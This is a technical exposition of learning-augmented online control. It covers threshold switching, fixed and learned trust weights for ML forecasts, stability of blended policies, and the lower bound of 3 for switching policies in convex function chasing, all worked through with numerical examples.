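Robustness comes from choosing σ so small that the first wrong forecast, the one for step s, triggers the switch. The forecasts for earlier steps were right, but the controller's earlier actions also relied on forecasts for step s and beyond, though less the further ahead those steps were. Suppose that in the room all forecasts from step s onwards are too high by e. The controller then cools too much by e at step s, by 0.382e one step earlier, by 0.146e two steps earlier, and so on. The excess cooling adds up to at most 1.618e, however long the run has been. Forecasts and disturbances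 have a maximum size, so e does too, and the damage before the switch is at most a constant that does not depend on T.

The fallback then takes over in the wrong state, which in the room is about 1.17e degrees too cold. Li and colleagues compare it with an imaginary controller that starts from the same wrong state but knows every later disturbance. The gap between the imaginary controller's path and the optimal path is multiplied by F at every step. In the room, 38% of the gap is left after one step, 15% after two, and less than 1% after five. The wrong start therefore adds only a constant to the imaginary controller's cost, and the fallback's cost is at most C_min times the imaginary controller's cost. *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (2026) describes the same mechanism in another setting. When an algorithm changes the trajectory it is trying to follow, the jump between the old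 and new trajectories acts on the system like one more disturbance, and feedback can remove it.

If the optimum costs J₁ before the switch and J₂ after it, the threshold rule costs at most

J₁ + constant + C_min·(J₂ + constant) ≤ C_min·OPT + constant.

Dividing by OPT gives a ratio of at most C_min + constant/OPT. (One line of the published proof has a weaker estimate for the effect of the wrong start, which would double the ratio. The lines before it establish the estimate that the argument needs.)

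No rule can improve on either figure. A consistency below 1 would mean beating the offline optimum, and a robustness below C_min is impossible because an adversary can supply forecasts that contain no information. In ski rental, by contrast, good consistency rules out good robustness, because the skier's single large payment may be several times the optimum for the whole season. A controller sees each error one step later and loses a limited amount to it, so on a long enough run the loss from trusting the predictor becomes negligible.

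### When the constant does not vanish

That last step requires OPT to grow without limit as the run gets longer, but Li and colleagues assume only that OPT is greater than zero. Suppose the forecast is that the sun will warm the room by one degree every hour, but it warms the room by 0.1 degrees in the first hour and not at all after that. The controller cools by one degree, leaving the room 0.9 degrees too cold. The forecast error is 0.9, so any σ up to 0.9 triggers the switch. The first action costs 1, and returning to the target costs 1.618 × 0.9² ≈ 1.31, for a total of 2.31. The optimum is about 0.0062. The ratio is therefore about 374, more than a hundred times C_min, however long the run continues. Under steady sunshine, OPT grows by 1 at every step, so the same loss soon becomes insignificant.

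Yu and colleagues point to the extreme case of no disturbances, where the optimal cost is zero and any controller that acts on a wrong forecast has an infinite ratio. They use a weaker standard that allows an additive constant independent of T, which fits the threshold rule's guarantee better than a plain ratio does. *Learning-Augmented Control* (2025), by Li, the 2021 paper's first author, divides the loss from prediction errors by the optimal cost and simplifies the bound under an explicit condition that this cost grows at least in proportion to the horizon. Systems under constant disturbance meet this condition, but mostly undisturbed ones may not.

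The limit on forecast size also matters because the cost is quadratic. If sunshine is forecast to add ten degrees an hour and none arrives, the first action and the recovery from it have a combined cost of about 262, 100 times the cost for a one-degree forecast. An operator can enforce a limit by restricting forecasts to the physically plausible range before they reach the controller.

### The objection to a tiny threshold

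Li and colleagues present the threshold rule as a warm-up and call it unsatisfying. Their proof makes the threshold σ arbitrarily small, so in practice the controller drops the predictor after any real error. In the room example, if the controller kept following a predictor that is always 1% too high, its cost would be 1.0003 per step. With a tiny σ, it drops the predictor after the first step, and its cost rises to 3.618 per step. Consistency and robustness do not measure this loss. Li and colleagues therefore seek bounds that hold for every level of error, and replace the switch with a weighted mixture of the two actions. The weight is either fixed (λ-confident control) or learned during the run (self-tuning control).

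The guarantee holds for any σ that stays fixed as T grows, though a larger σ makes the additive constant larger. If the total error never reaches σ, the cost-gap formula limits the extra cost in the room to 2.618σ², however long the run is. If the total does reach σ, the errors before the switch add up to little more than σ, and their effects on the temperature fade as before. A designer can therefore choose σ = 10 instead of σ = 0.001 and keep both the 1-consistency and the robustness of C_min + o(1), though the larger threshold only delays the loss.

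### Switching time under a steady error

Under a steady error of size e, the total reaches σ after σ/e steps. That number does not depend on the length of the run, so on a long run the controller follows the predictor for only a small part of the time. With forecasts 25% too high and σ = 10, the predictor is in use for 40 steps at a cost of 1.164 each. Over 1,000 steps the average is

(40 × 1.164 + 960 × 3.618) / 1,000 ≈ 3.52.

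Following the predictor throughout would have given an average cost of 1.164 per step, and ignoring it 3.618. The rule achieved only 4% of the possible reduction. Its average cost would have been 2.64 over 100 steps and 3.61 over 10,000.

More generally, each step with the predictor costs 2.618(1 − e²) less than a step without it. Multiplying by the number of steps before the switch and dividing by T gives an average cost of

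3.618 − 2.618 · (σ/T) · (1/e − e),

as long as σ/e is at most T. If e is below 1, the predictor is useful and a larger σ lowers the average. If e is above 1, the predictor does harm and a larger σ raises it. In both cases only the ratio σ/T matters. The table shows the average cost over 1,000 steps for two thresholds.

| Error e | Never switching | σ = 10: steps before switch | σ = 10: average cost | σ = 300: steps before switch | σ = 300: average cost |
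|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 100 | 3.36 | no switch | 1.03 |
| 0.25 | 1.16 | 40 | 3.52 | no switch | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 20 | 3.58 | 600 | 2.44 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 5 | 3.66 | 150 | 4.80 |
| 5 | 66.5 | 2 | 3.74 | 60 | 7.39 |

With σ = 10, every average is close to 3.618, so the rule behaves much like a controller without a predictor. With σ = 300, the rule makes full use of forecasts that are wrong by 0.25, but forecasts that are wrong by 5 make the average twice as high as it would be with no predictor.

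### A threshold that grows with the horizon

The obvious repair, setting σ in proportion to the length of the run (σ = cT), leaves the robustness worse than C_min however long the run. A predictor whose average error stays below c never reaches the threshold, but one with a steady error e above c stays in control for a fraction c/e of the run. The resulting harm grows in proportion to T, as OPT does, so it no longer disappears from the ratio.

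Suppose the designer of the room's controller knows that errors can be as large as 5 and wants an average cost of at most 4 under steady sunshine. The formula then allows a threshold of about 30 for 1,000 steps, or c = 0.03. A predictor that is wrong by 0.25 reaches this threshold after 120 steps, and the average cost is 3.32. The designer has given up about a tenth of the worst-case guarantee and still gets only 12% of what the predictor could save. A full worst-case design would also have to allow for varying errors and disturbances, which could only lower the limit on c.

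A threshold that grows more slowly than T, such as σ = √T, restores the robustness guarantee because the harm becomes negligible relative to OPT, but the benefit becomes negligible too. With an error of 0.25, the controller follows the predictor for 4% of a run of 10,000 steps and 0.4% of a run of a million. It can follow a predictor with a steady error for a fixed share of the run only if σ grows in proportion to T, but then it also follows a much worse predictor for a fixed share.

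### What the running total misses

The total δ is also a rough measure of harm, because it adds up the sizes of the errors and ignores their direction. If the forecasts are alternately 0.25 too high and 0.25 too low, the errors partly cancel in the cost-gap formula. Following the predictor then costs 1.033 per step instead of 1.164, which cuts the extra cost to a fifth, but δ still reaches 10 after 40 steps. For their other results, Li and colleagues measure error by the sum of the squared sizes of the ψₜ, which allows for cancellation. A controller cannot compute that sum as it runs, because each ψₜ includes errors in forecasts for future steps.

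Because δ never falls, the controller cannot return to a predictor that has recovered. In a run of 1,000 steps where one early forecast is wrong by 10 and the rest are exact, following the predictor throughout gives a total cost of about 1,117, of which the mistake accounts for 117. With σ = 10, that one error makes the controller switch, and the total cost is about 3,700. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii's caching rule avoids this problem by restarting its count with each chain of evictions.

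### Where the rule works well

The threshold rule requires one addition and one comparison per step. The value of δ and the time of the switch depend only on the logged forecasts and disturbances, so an auditor can recompute both without access to the predictor. After the switch, the system runs on the fallback alone, so the fallback's existing test results and certificates apply again once the effects of the switch have faded. A weight that changes at every step is harder to check because the system runs on a mixture that nobody has tested separately.

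Switching only once also avoids instability. Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026), in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, note that when a system switches rapidly between several modes of operation, its state can grow without limit even if every mode is stable by itself. Engineers usually prevent this by requiring a minimum time in each mode. Switching between the two policies in the room does not cause this problem, because they respond to the temperature in the same way and differ only in how they use forecasts. If the fallback responds differently, the problem can occur, and a permanent switch to it removes the need for a minimum time. A later rule, Trust-and-Switch, also switches only once.

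Li and colleagues' experiments, on a robot, the charging station and a pole balanced on a cart, test only the weighted policies, so the evidence for the threshold rule is the theorem and calculations like those above. The calculations favour the rule when a predictor is either very accurate or badly broken. Suppose the room's predictor is wrong by 0.01 for 600 steps and then fails, with every later forecast wrong by 5. The total error is 6 when the failure begins and 11 one step later, which exceeds the threshold of σ = 10, so the controller switches after a single bad forecast. Over 1,000 steps its average loss is about 2.1 per step, compared with 3.6 for ignoring the forecasts and about 27 for never switching.

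## Replacing the switch with an adjustable weight, 2021 to 2025

A controller can discount its forecasts instead of dropping them. In what Li and colleagues call λ-confident control, the controller multiplies the forecast term of its action by a trust weight λ between 0 and 1:

uₜ = −Kxₜ − λ(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹Bᵀ · Σ (Fᵀ)^(τ−t) P ŵ_τ.

At λ = 1 the controller fully trusts the forecasts, and at λ = 0 it applies u = −Kx. For any weight in between, its action is the weighted average of the two, so it acts as if it fully trusted a forecast of λŵ instead of ŵ. In the room that sunshine steadily warms by one degree an hour, a controller with λ = 0.8 and exact forecasts prepares for only 0.8 degrees an hour. The room settles about a third of a degree too warm, and the cost per step is 1.10 instead of 1.

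### What a fixed weight guarantees

The cost-gap formula still applies, with w − λŵ in place of w − ŵ. This difference has two parts:

w − λŵ = λ(w − ŵ) + (1 − λ)w.

The first part is the predictor's error, reduced by λ. The second is the share of the true disturbance for which the controller does not prepare. From this split, Li and colleagues prove that the competitive ratio is at most

1 + 2‖H‖ · min{ λ²E/OPT + (1 − λ)²/C , 1/C + λ²W/OPT }.

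E is the total prediction error, the sum of the squared sizes of the ψₜ. W is the same sum computed from the forecasts instead of their errors. C is a constant of the system, chosen so that OPT is at least C times the same sum computed from the true disturbances.

In the first expression, λ²E/OPT is the harm from wrong forecasts, and (1 − λ)²/C is the harm from discounting right ones. The second expression doesn't contain E, so it applies when the errors are very large. It limits the harm based on the size of the forecasts.

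In the room, C is about 0.146, and the first expression gives a bound of 1 + 0.76λ²E/OPT + 5.24(1 − λ)². The factor of 2 in the theorem covers the worst case, in which the two parts are equal and act in the same direction. With exact forecasts only the second part remains, so the factor is unnecessary and the consistency is 1 + 2.618(1 − λ)², which is 1.10 for λ = 0.8 and 1.65 for λ = 0.5.

The threshold rule looks better than a fixed weight on both standard measures. Its consistency is exactly 1, and its robustness approaches C_min on long runs. A fixed weight's robustness depends on how large the forecasts can be. If the forecast is −10 degrees when the truth is 1, a controller with λ = 0.5 does about 95 times as badly as the optimal controller. In 2024, Li, Liu and Yue proved in *Disentangling Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted ML Predictions* that a fixed weight whose consistency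 approaches 1 on long runs cannot have bounded robustness.

When forecasts are neither perfect nor terrible, the comparison often reverses. If the sunshine is always 1 and the forecast is always f, a fixed weight λ gives a cost of 1 + 2.618(1 − λf)² per step. The table compares average costs over 1,000 steps, and ignoring the forecasts gives 3.62 in every row.

| Forecast (true value 1) | Full trust | Threshold, σ = 10 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.5 |
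|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.65 |
| 1.25 | 1.16 | 3.52 | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| 1.5 | 1.65 | 3.58 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 1.94 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 3.66 | 6.13 | 1.65 |
| 6 | 66.5 | 3.74 | 38.8 | 11.5 |
| −1 | 11.5 | 3.66 | 9.48 | 6.89 |

A weight of 0.5 does better than ignoring the forecast when the forecast is between 0 and 4, while trusting it fully does better only between 0 and 2. The threshold rule does better than the 0.5 weight when the forecast is exact, is far too high or has the wrong sign.

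### Forecasts that are twice the truth

The row for a forecast of 2 shows a limit on switching that no choice of threshold can remove. A controller that ignores the forecasts prepares for one degree too little, which makes ψₜ in the cost-gap formula 2.618. One that follows them prepares for one degree too much, which makes ψₜ −2.618. The formula squares ψₜ, so each step adds the same cost under either policy, and every schedule of switches costs 3.618 per step, even one chosen with full knowledge of the future. With λ = 0.5, ψₜ is zero and the cost is 1, the optimum.

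Alternating between the two policies every hour keeps the temperature closer to the target, within 0.72 degrees instead of 1.62, but the controller must then heat by 0.45 degrees in one hour and cool by 2.45 in the next. The average cost is about 0.52 for the temperature and 3.09 for the heating and cooling, which again adds up to about 3.62.

This result doesn't require steady sunshine. Whenever each forecast is exactly double the disturbance, every switching schedule has the same cost as ignoring the forecasts, and λ = 0.5 gives the optimal cost. The size of the advantage depends on the kind of error. If the forecasts are half the truth, the best weight between 0 and 1 is 1, so blending is no better than full trust. If the errors are random with mean zero, are independent of the disturbances and have the same variance as them, λ = 0.5 halves the expected excess over OPT compared with either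 pure policy. The remaining half comes from noise that a single weight cannot remove.

In *Maximizing the Value of Predictions in Control*, Lin, Yeh and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier guarantees for relying on the size of the forecast error and ignoring the statistical dependence between forecasts and disturbances. They define a forecast's prediction power as the reduction in control cost from using it optimally instead of ignoring it. By this measure, a forecast that is always twice the true disturbance is as valuable as an exact one, despite its large error, because a controller can halve it.

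### Learning the weight from past forecasts

No one can know before the run that 0.5 is the right weight, so Li and colleagues' self-tuning control estimates it from past forecasts and outcomes. At step t, it chooses the weight that would have minimised the cost gap so far. For each past step s, let aₛ be the discounted sum of the disturbances from s up to the latest observation, and let fₛ be the same sum computed from the forecasts. The weight is

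λₜ = Σ fₛᵀHaₛ / Σ fₛᵀHfₛ.

This is a least-squares fit of outcomes to forecasts. In the room with steady values, it reduces to the true disturbance divided by the forecast. If the forecasts are twice the true disturbance, the controller sets λ to 0.5 after one observation, and its cost is 1 per step from then on. A threshold rule with σ = 10 would switch after ten steps, and its cost would be 3.618 per step before and after the switch.

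Self-tuning also recovers from isolated mistakes. In the earlier 1,000-step run, where one early forecast was wrong by 10, the mistake lowers the weight sharply, but each later forecast raises it again. The total cost is about 1,200, compared with about 3,700 for the threshold rule.

Li and colleagues first bound the controller's regret, which is the difference between its cost and the cost of the best fixed weight in hindsight. This bound grows with the amount of variation in the disturbances and forecasts over the run. They then use the guarantee for a fixed weight. The first expression in that guarantee is smallest at λ = OPT/(OPT + C·E), where its value is E/(OPT + C·E). The competitive ratio of self-tuning control is therefore at most

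1 + 2‖H‖ · E/(OPT + C·E) + a term for the variation.

When E is small, the middle term grows in proportion to the error. When E is large, it levels off at 2‖H‖/C, because the best weight falls towards zero and the controller uses less of the forecast. Without the variation term, the bound for the room is 1.05 when the forecasts are 10% too high and 3.62 when they are 100% too high, and it never exceeds 6.24. A single formula covers consistency, smoothness and robustness, provided the variation term is small.

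### Forecasts that fail after earning trust

The variation term matters because a controller that learns from its whole history reacts slowly to change. Suppose the forecasts are exact for 600 steps and then fall to −4 for the remaining 400, while the sunshine stays at 1. After m bad forecasts, the least-squares weight is about (600 − 4m)/(600 + 16m). It is still 0.74 after 10 bad forecasts and reaches zero only after 150. If the controller keeps the weight between 0 and 1, its average cost over the run is about 3.7. The threshold rule with σ = 10 switches after two bad forecasts, and its average cost is about 2.2.

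The regret in this run is still small because self-tuning does almost as well as the best fixed weight in hindsight, which is 0 and gives a loss of 3.6 per step. A single weight for the whole run is a poor benchmark when forecast quality changes. The loss before the weight reaches zero is roughly proportional to the number of good forecasts that came first, so an adversary can increase it by supplying good forecasts for longer. The threshold rule loses at most a constant amount after such a failure.

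The direction of the failure also matters. If the forecasts jump to 6 instead of falling to −4, the errors are the same size, but self-tuning averages about 2.1, slightly better than the threshold rule. Forecasts of 6 have the right sign, so they help when given a small positive weight, whereas forecasts of −4 do harm at every positive weight.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are loose when the variation is high. They also assume in their proof that every learned weight lies between 0 and 1. Least squares can produce weights outside this range, since forecasts of half the true disturbance give a weight of 2 and forecasts of the wrong sign give a negative weight. Clipping the weight keeps it in range but prevents the controller from fully correcting such forecasts.

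In their experiments with the charging station, the pole on a cart and the robot, which follows a path it does not know in advance, they create forecasts by adding random errors to the true disturbances. They draw the error at each step independently from the same distribution, and compare fixed weights with the self-tuned weight at different levels of error. Such errors suit self-tuning, because the predictor is equally reliable throughout and one weight is right for the whole run. Neither these experiments nor the later ones described below include the threshold rule, so there is no measured comparison between a fixed threshold and a learned weight.

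### Learning with a delay, and under constraints

Li's *Learning-Augmented Control* (2025) extends the method to nonlinear systems with limits on their states and actions, and removes the variation term from the guarantee. The controller uses model predictive control, which means that at every step it plans its actions over the next k steps. It receives forecasts for those steps and also has safe nominal values for the same quantities, such as zero for an unknown disturbance. It plans from a weighted average of the two, with weight λ on the forecasts and 1 − λ on the nominal values.

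Li blends the inputs to the planner, which makes it possible to prove that a feasible plan always exists, even if λ changes at every step. Forecasts and nominal values both come from a convex set of possible values, so any blend of them is in the set too. The proof also assumes that if an action keeps the system within its limits for one value in the set, it does so for every other value. This condition is demanding because, near the edge of the permitted range, an action that is safe under mild sunshine may not be safe under strong sunshine.

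The controller cannot fully score the forecasts made at step t until step t + k, when it has seen all the outcomes they covered. It therefore starts from the weight it used k steps ago, moves it in the direction that would have reduced the error of that step's forecasts, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. With k = 5, the weights at steps 0, 5, 10 and so on form one of five separate chains of updates. Li proves that the regret in the error measure over T steps is at most a constant times √(Tk + k²). For k = 5, the square root is about 32 for 200 steps and 316 for 20,000, so the bound on regret per step falls to about a tenth.

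Because each update depends on recent errors and the current weight, a long record of good forecasts does not slow the response. In the earlier example, when the forecast falls to −4, the squared error at weight λ is (1 + 4λ)², whose slope at λ = 1 is 40. With the learning rate of 0.05 used in Li's experiments, one update would lower the weight by 2, enough to take it from 1 to 0. The drawback of this fast response is that a single bad forecast can also drive the weight to zero.

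The competitive ratio is at most 1 + 2√ζ + ζ, where ζ is proportional to the sum of three losses divided by the optimal cost. One loss comes from planning only k steps ahead, and another is the regret from learning the weight. The third is ab/(a + b), where a is the predictor's total squared error and b is the nominal values' total squared error. This loss never exceeds the smaller of a and b, and it levels off as a grows, as the error term in the 2021 bound does.

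For linear quadratic control, Li gives a sharper version of the third loss. Let e be the list of all forecast errors and w the list of the corresponding disturbances. The loss is then

(‖e‖²‖w‖² − ⟨e, w⟩²) / ‖e − w‖²,

where ⟨e, w⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. If every forecast is double the disturbance, e equals −w and the loss is zero, in agreement with the room example. But the formula assumes that the controller can use the best weight of any size. It also gives zero for forecasts of half the disturbance, where the best weight is 2 and a controller limited to λ = 1 would cost 1.65 per step in the room. The guarantee therefore needs the further condition that the best weight lies between 0 and 1.

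Li states a lower bound of the same form for every policy, which would make the result tight up to a constant. However, the proof considers only policies with a single fixed weight. A policy that changes its weight can do better than all of these, as the threshold rule does when exact forecasts suddenly fail. The proof also relies on an inequality that fails when errors in successive forecasts cancel. In the room, errors of −0.382 for the coming hour and 1 for the hour after leave the controller's action unchanged. Li leaves the question of a lower bound open for general nonlinear systems.

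The experiments cover the case that the 2021 tests left out. A simulated robot follows a path for 200 steps with forecasts five steps ahead. The forecasts are perfect in the first and last thirds, but in the middle third Li adds large errors to them at two of every five steps. The controller that relies on its forecasts becomes unstable under this attack, while the learned weight drops nearly to zero. Learning-Augmented Control has the lowest total cost of the four controllers tested, which include self-tuning control and the policy that ignores forecasts. In a second test, on a nonlinear model of a robot arm, it also has smaller jumps in cost during the attack.

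### A separate weight for each source of error

A single weight cannot make full use of a forecast that combines reliable and unreliable parts. Suppose the room gets steady warmth from the sun, which the predictor forecasts exactly, and random warmth from its occupants, for which the predictor produces unrelated random numbers. Both the random warmth and its forecast have mean 0 and variance 1. A single weight must compromise between using the sun forecast and ignoring the occupant forecast. The best single weight is about 0.69, and its cost per step is 0.81 higher than that of using a weight of 1 for the sun and 0 for the occupants.

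DISC, an algorithm from Li and colleagues' 2024 paper on disentangling, learns a weight for each such component. It first separates the observed disturbances into their sources using independent component analysis, then predicts each source. Source i contributes a term of the form ε(i)/(T/w + ε(i)) to the competitive ratio, where ε(i) is the prediction error for that source and w is here the length of the forecast window. Each source's contribution levels off separately as its error grows, so one very inaccurate forecast does not stop the controller from using the others.

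This bound has no term for variation in the disturbances, but it assumes that the total movement of the weights grows more slowly than the length of the run. It also includes a term for errors in separating the sources. The standard separation methods assume that the sources are statistically independent, which may not be true when, for example, the same weather affects both solar and wind power.

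In a 200-step simulation of voltage control on a grid with 11 nodes, the wind supply changes from an irregular to a regular pattern at step 100, and the solar supply turns into random noise at step 110. The weight on the wind forecasts then gradually rises, while the weight on the solar forecasts falls. Household consumption is random throughout, and the weight on its forecasts falls towards zero. A controller with one threshold for the total error could not drop the solar forecasts without also dropping the wind forecasts.

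### When blending makes a system unstable

In λ-confident control, both policies respond to the current state x with −Kx, so every blend of them does too, and deviations shrink at the same rate whatever the weight. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control*, show that this guarantee no longer holds when one of the policies is a black box that may respond to the state differently.

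The problem arises even in linear systems. For example, two neighbouring rooms might deviate from the target by x and y. One controller makes the next deviations 4y and 0, and the other makes them 0 and 4x. Either controller alone removes every deviation within two steps. A blend with λ = 0.5 gives 2y and 2x, so the deviations double at every step.

Suppose that a system has at least two dimensions and that its controller has as many independent actions as there are dimensions. Li and colleagues prove that for any weight strictly between 0 and 1 and almost any linear controller, there is a second linear controller that is stable by itself but makes the blend unstable. The exception is a first controller that removes every deviation in one step. Testing the two controllers separately therefore cannot establish that their blend is safe, although the theorem does not mean that a typical blend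 is unstable.

Alternating between the two controllers in the example is even worse because it can multiply a deviation by 16 every two steps. A single permanent switch avoids this growth.

Li and colleagues' remedy is close to a permanent switch, but gradual. The weight on the black-box policy starts at 1, never rises, and drops by at least a fixed amount α at every step unless the system has already reached its target. With α = 0.01, the safe linear controller has full control after at most 100 steps. From then on, the system is as stable as that controller makes it, however badly the black box behaved.

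The proof allows the system to have a nonlinear part that the safe controller's model leaves out, as long as that part does not respond too strongly to changes in the state and the action. For a system with the room's constants, a change of one unit may alter the nonlinear part by at most about 0.38. Under this condition, deviations eventually shrink at a geometric rate, though the bound on them also depends on how long the black box keeps some control. The guarantee on cost is weaker because a bounded competitive ratio requires both a small nonlinear part and a near-optimal black box, whereas the linear results bound the ratio even for bad predictions.

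Li and colleagues tested the method on a charging station with five chargers. They trained a neural-network policy on real charging sessions from May to August 2019 and evaluated it on later periods, some of them after the pandemic had changed when people arrived to charge. The table shows average total rewards, so higher numbers are better.

| Test period | Neural network alone | Adaptive weight |
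|---|---|---|
| September–December 2019 | 1,602 | 1,489 |
| February–May 2020 | 766 | 840 |
| May–August 2021 | 1,540 | 1,951 |

The adaptive weight lowered the reward by 7% while conditions resembled the training data, and raised it by 10% and 27% in the two later periods. In the cart-pole test, Li and colleagues gave the safe controller a model with twice the true masses of the cart and pole. The adaptive policy still kept the pole balanced from large starting angles that made two of the four pre-trained networks unstable.

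## Why no switching policy beats a factor of 3 in convex problems, 2022

In many problems, one decision affects the next only through the movement cost, so averaging the decisions of two policies cannot make a feedback loop unstable. For this setting, Christianson and colleagues prove that any switching policy with some robustness has a consistency of at least 3, while a policy that averages decisions can do better.

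### Chasing convex functions

Convex function chasing is a metrical task system in which each decision is a point in d-dimensional space, such as the number of active servers in each of d data centres. As before, the decision-maker incurs a per-step cost plus a movement cost. Every per-step cost function is convex, so the cost of a weighted average of two decisions is never more than the same weighted average of their costs. Convex body chasing is the special case in which movement is the only cost and each decision must lie in a given convex set Kₜ, meaning that any point on the straight line between two permitted decisions is also permitted.

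The best general fallback is Sellke's functional Steiner point algorithm, which has a competitive ratio of d for bodies and d + 1 for functions in any norm (measure of distance). In *A Linear Lower Bound for Convex Body Chasing in Every Norm*, Christianson (2026) proved with the help of OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For Euclidean distance, the best earlier lower bound was of order √d. With 50 data centres, the fallback's guarantee is a factor of about 50, so a good predictor could save a great deal.

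### Searching a line with a hint

The doubling combiner of Antoniadis and colleagues has a factor of 9 against both the predictor and the fallback. To lower the factor against the predictor, Christianson and colleagues use a version of the line search in which the searcher receives a hint about which way the gate lies. Angelopoulos (2020), in *Online Search With a Hint*, analyses a searcher who alternates between the two directions but walks further in the suggested one. The turning points are 1, b², b⁴, … on the suggested side and δb, δb³, … on the other, with b > 1 and δ at most 1. The ratio of distance walked to distance of the gate is at most

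1 + 2(b² + δb³)/(b² − 1) if the hint is right, and

1 + 2(b² + b³/δ)/(b² − 1) if it is wrong.

At b = 2 and δ = 1, the searcher ignores the hint, and both ratios are 9. As b grows and δb shrinks, the ratio for a correct hint approaches 3 and the ratio for a wrong one grows without limit. Angelopoulos proves that no strategy can improve one ratio without worsening the other.

The factor can't go below 3 because a searcher who wants any protection against a wrong hint must turn back at some distance X. If the gate is just beyond X, the searcher walks X out, X back and X out again, for a total of about 3X, plus the trip in the other direction.

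A searcher who insists on the best possible worst-case ratio, 9, gains nothing from knowing the likely direction, because a wrong hint raises the ratio above 9 whenever δ is below 1. A one-bit hint can still help if it encodes something else. Angelopoulos gives one that lowers the ratio to 1 + 4√2 ≈ 6.66 while keeping the worst case at 9, and shows that no one-bit hint can bring it below 5. *Competitive Search in the Line and the Star with Predictions* (2023) gives tight bounds for hints of any length and extends the trade-offs to searches along several roads that meet at one point.

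### The SWITCH algorithm

SWITCH turns this search into a combiner. The predictor's simulated cost is the distance on the suggested side, and the fallback's simulated cost is the distance on the other. With the parameters that Christianson and colleagues choose, the fallback's budget is ε/4 times the predictor's preceding budget, and the predictor's budget grows by a factor of 1 + 4/ε from one turn to the next. At ε = 1, the predictor's budgets are 1, 5, 25 and so on, and the fallback's are 0.25, 1.25, 6.25 and so on.

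Suppose the predictor's total cost comes to just over 25. SWITCH has followed it up to 25, crossed to the fallback, used up the budget of 6.25, and crossed back. By the same accounting as for the doubling combiner, the total is at most

2(1 + 0.25 + 5 + 1.25 + 25 + 6.25) + 25 = 102.5,

or 4.1 times the predictor's cost. Of this, 75 comes from covering the distance of 25 three times.

For general ε, SWITCH costs at most 3 + ε + ε²/8 times as much as the predictor and at most 5 + ε/2 + 16/ε + 32/ε² times as much as the fallback, provided the fallback's cost is at least 1. Christianson and colleagues summarise these factors as 3 + O(ε) and 5 + O(1/ε²). If the fallback has competitive ratio C, SWITCH's robustness is C times its factor against the fallback.

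### The proof that 3 is the limit

Christianson and colleagues prove that no switching policy can get below a factor of 3. Their proof uses an adversary who chooses both the convex bodies and the predictor's decisions, in d dimensions with Euclidean distance, starting from the origin. The line search alone does not prove this limit, because the wrong direction on the line can be arbitrarily bad, whereas a fallback with a proven competitive ratio stays within a fixed factor of the optimum. Without the adversary proof, a policy might still have used that guarantee to get below 3.

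The first body fixes the first coordinate at 1 and leaves the others free. The adversary repeats this body until the fallback has almost stopped moving. A competitive fallback must eventually do so, because the optimum for the repeated body is 1 and the fallback can therefore move only a finite distance in total. The next body also fixes the second coordinate at 1 or −1, whichever is opposite in sign to the fallback's current value, so the fallback has to move by at least 1. The adversary waits for it to settle again, then fixes the third coordinate in the same way, and continues for up to 3√d rounds.

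The predictor goes straight to a corner of the cube, where each coordinate is 1 or −1. This corner is √d from the origin and satisfies every later body, so the predictor can stay there. The adversary can find the corner in advance by simulating the fallback. For the coordinates that no body will fix, the adversary picks the signs that put the corner as far as possible from all the fallback's resting points.

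If the policy ends every round at the fallback's position, it moves by at least 1 in each of 3√d rounds, so its total cost is at least 3√d, while the predictor's is √d.

Otherwise, the policy is at the predictor's corner at the end of some round, and has moved at least √d to get there. The adversary then keeps repeating the current body. The fallback stays almost still, while the predictor drifts away from it in tiny steps. The policy cannot follow the predictor forever, because the predictor's total movement grows without limit while the optimum for the repeated body stays fixed, so the policy would have no finite robustness. As soon as the policy returns to the fallback, the adversary presents a final body containing only the predictor's current position, and the policy must cross the gap again. If the fallback is about √d from the corner, the policy has made three trips of about √d and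 has also travelled the length of the predictor's drift three times.

A policy might still beat a factor of 3 if the fallback rests close to the corner, because the crossings would then be short. But the adversary chose the corner to be as far as possible from the resting points, so if one lies near it, another from a different round must lie near the opposite corner. (Only the coordinates that no body fixes matter here.) The fallback therefore travels from one side of the cube to the other at some time. If it visited the far side in an earlier round, the policy was there with it and has already travelled the extra distance. If the visit is still to come, the adversary resumes the rounds until the fallback gets there, which makes the crossings longer. Either way, the extra distance makes up for the short crossings.

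The smallest ratio in any of these cases is about 3√(1 − 3/√d). It is 2.51 for d = 100 and 2.95 for d = 10,000, and approaches 3 as d grows. A switching policy that works in every dimension with a consistency below 3 therefore cannot have finite robustness.

### Conditions on the limit

The bound reaches 3 only as the dimension grows, so the theorem does not rule out a switching policy with a consistency of, say, 2.6 in ten dimensions. Christianson and colleagues prove the result for Euclidean distance and state that it extends to some other norms, including the one that measures distance by the largest change in any coordinate. They measure consistency against the predictor's cost. The predictor's path is longer than necessary in several of the adversary's sequences, so the theorem does not directly cover policies that must do well only when the predictor is optimal.

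The fallback must be deterministic and must ignore the predictor. If it could use the predictor, the theorem would be trivially false, because a designer could define the fallback as a policy that averages the safe algorithm's decision with the predictor's, then "switch" to it at the first step.

The lower bound of 3 also requires the switching policy to be deterministic, because the adversary reacts to the policy's current position. The randomised combiner of Antoniadis and colleagues also switches, but on long inputs in a space of limited diameter its expected cost is well below 3 times the predictor's.

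### Moving only part of the way

A switching policy covers the same distance three times because it must either return all the way to the fallback or not move back at all. INTERP, an algorithm by Christianson and colleagues, takes positions between the predictor's and the fallback's.

1. If the fallback's total cost so far is at least ε/4 times the predictor's, take the predictor's decision.
2. Otherwise, keep the current distance from the fallback's last decision, but turn to face the predictor's new decision. If the predictor's decision is closer than that distance, go to it.
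3. Move towards the fallback by ε/4 times what the predictor has just paid.
4. Measure off the resulting distance from the fallback's new decision, along the straight line to the predictor's new decision, and take that point.

The chosen point always lies between the two decisions, so it is permitted whenever both of them are, and its per-step cost is no higher than the corresponding average of theirs.

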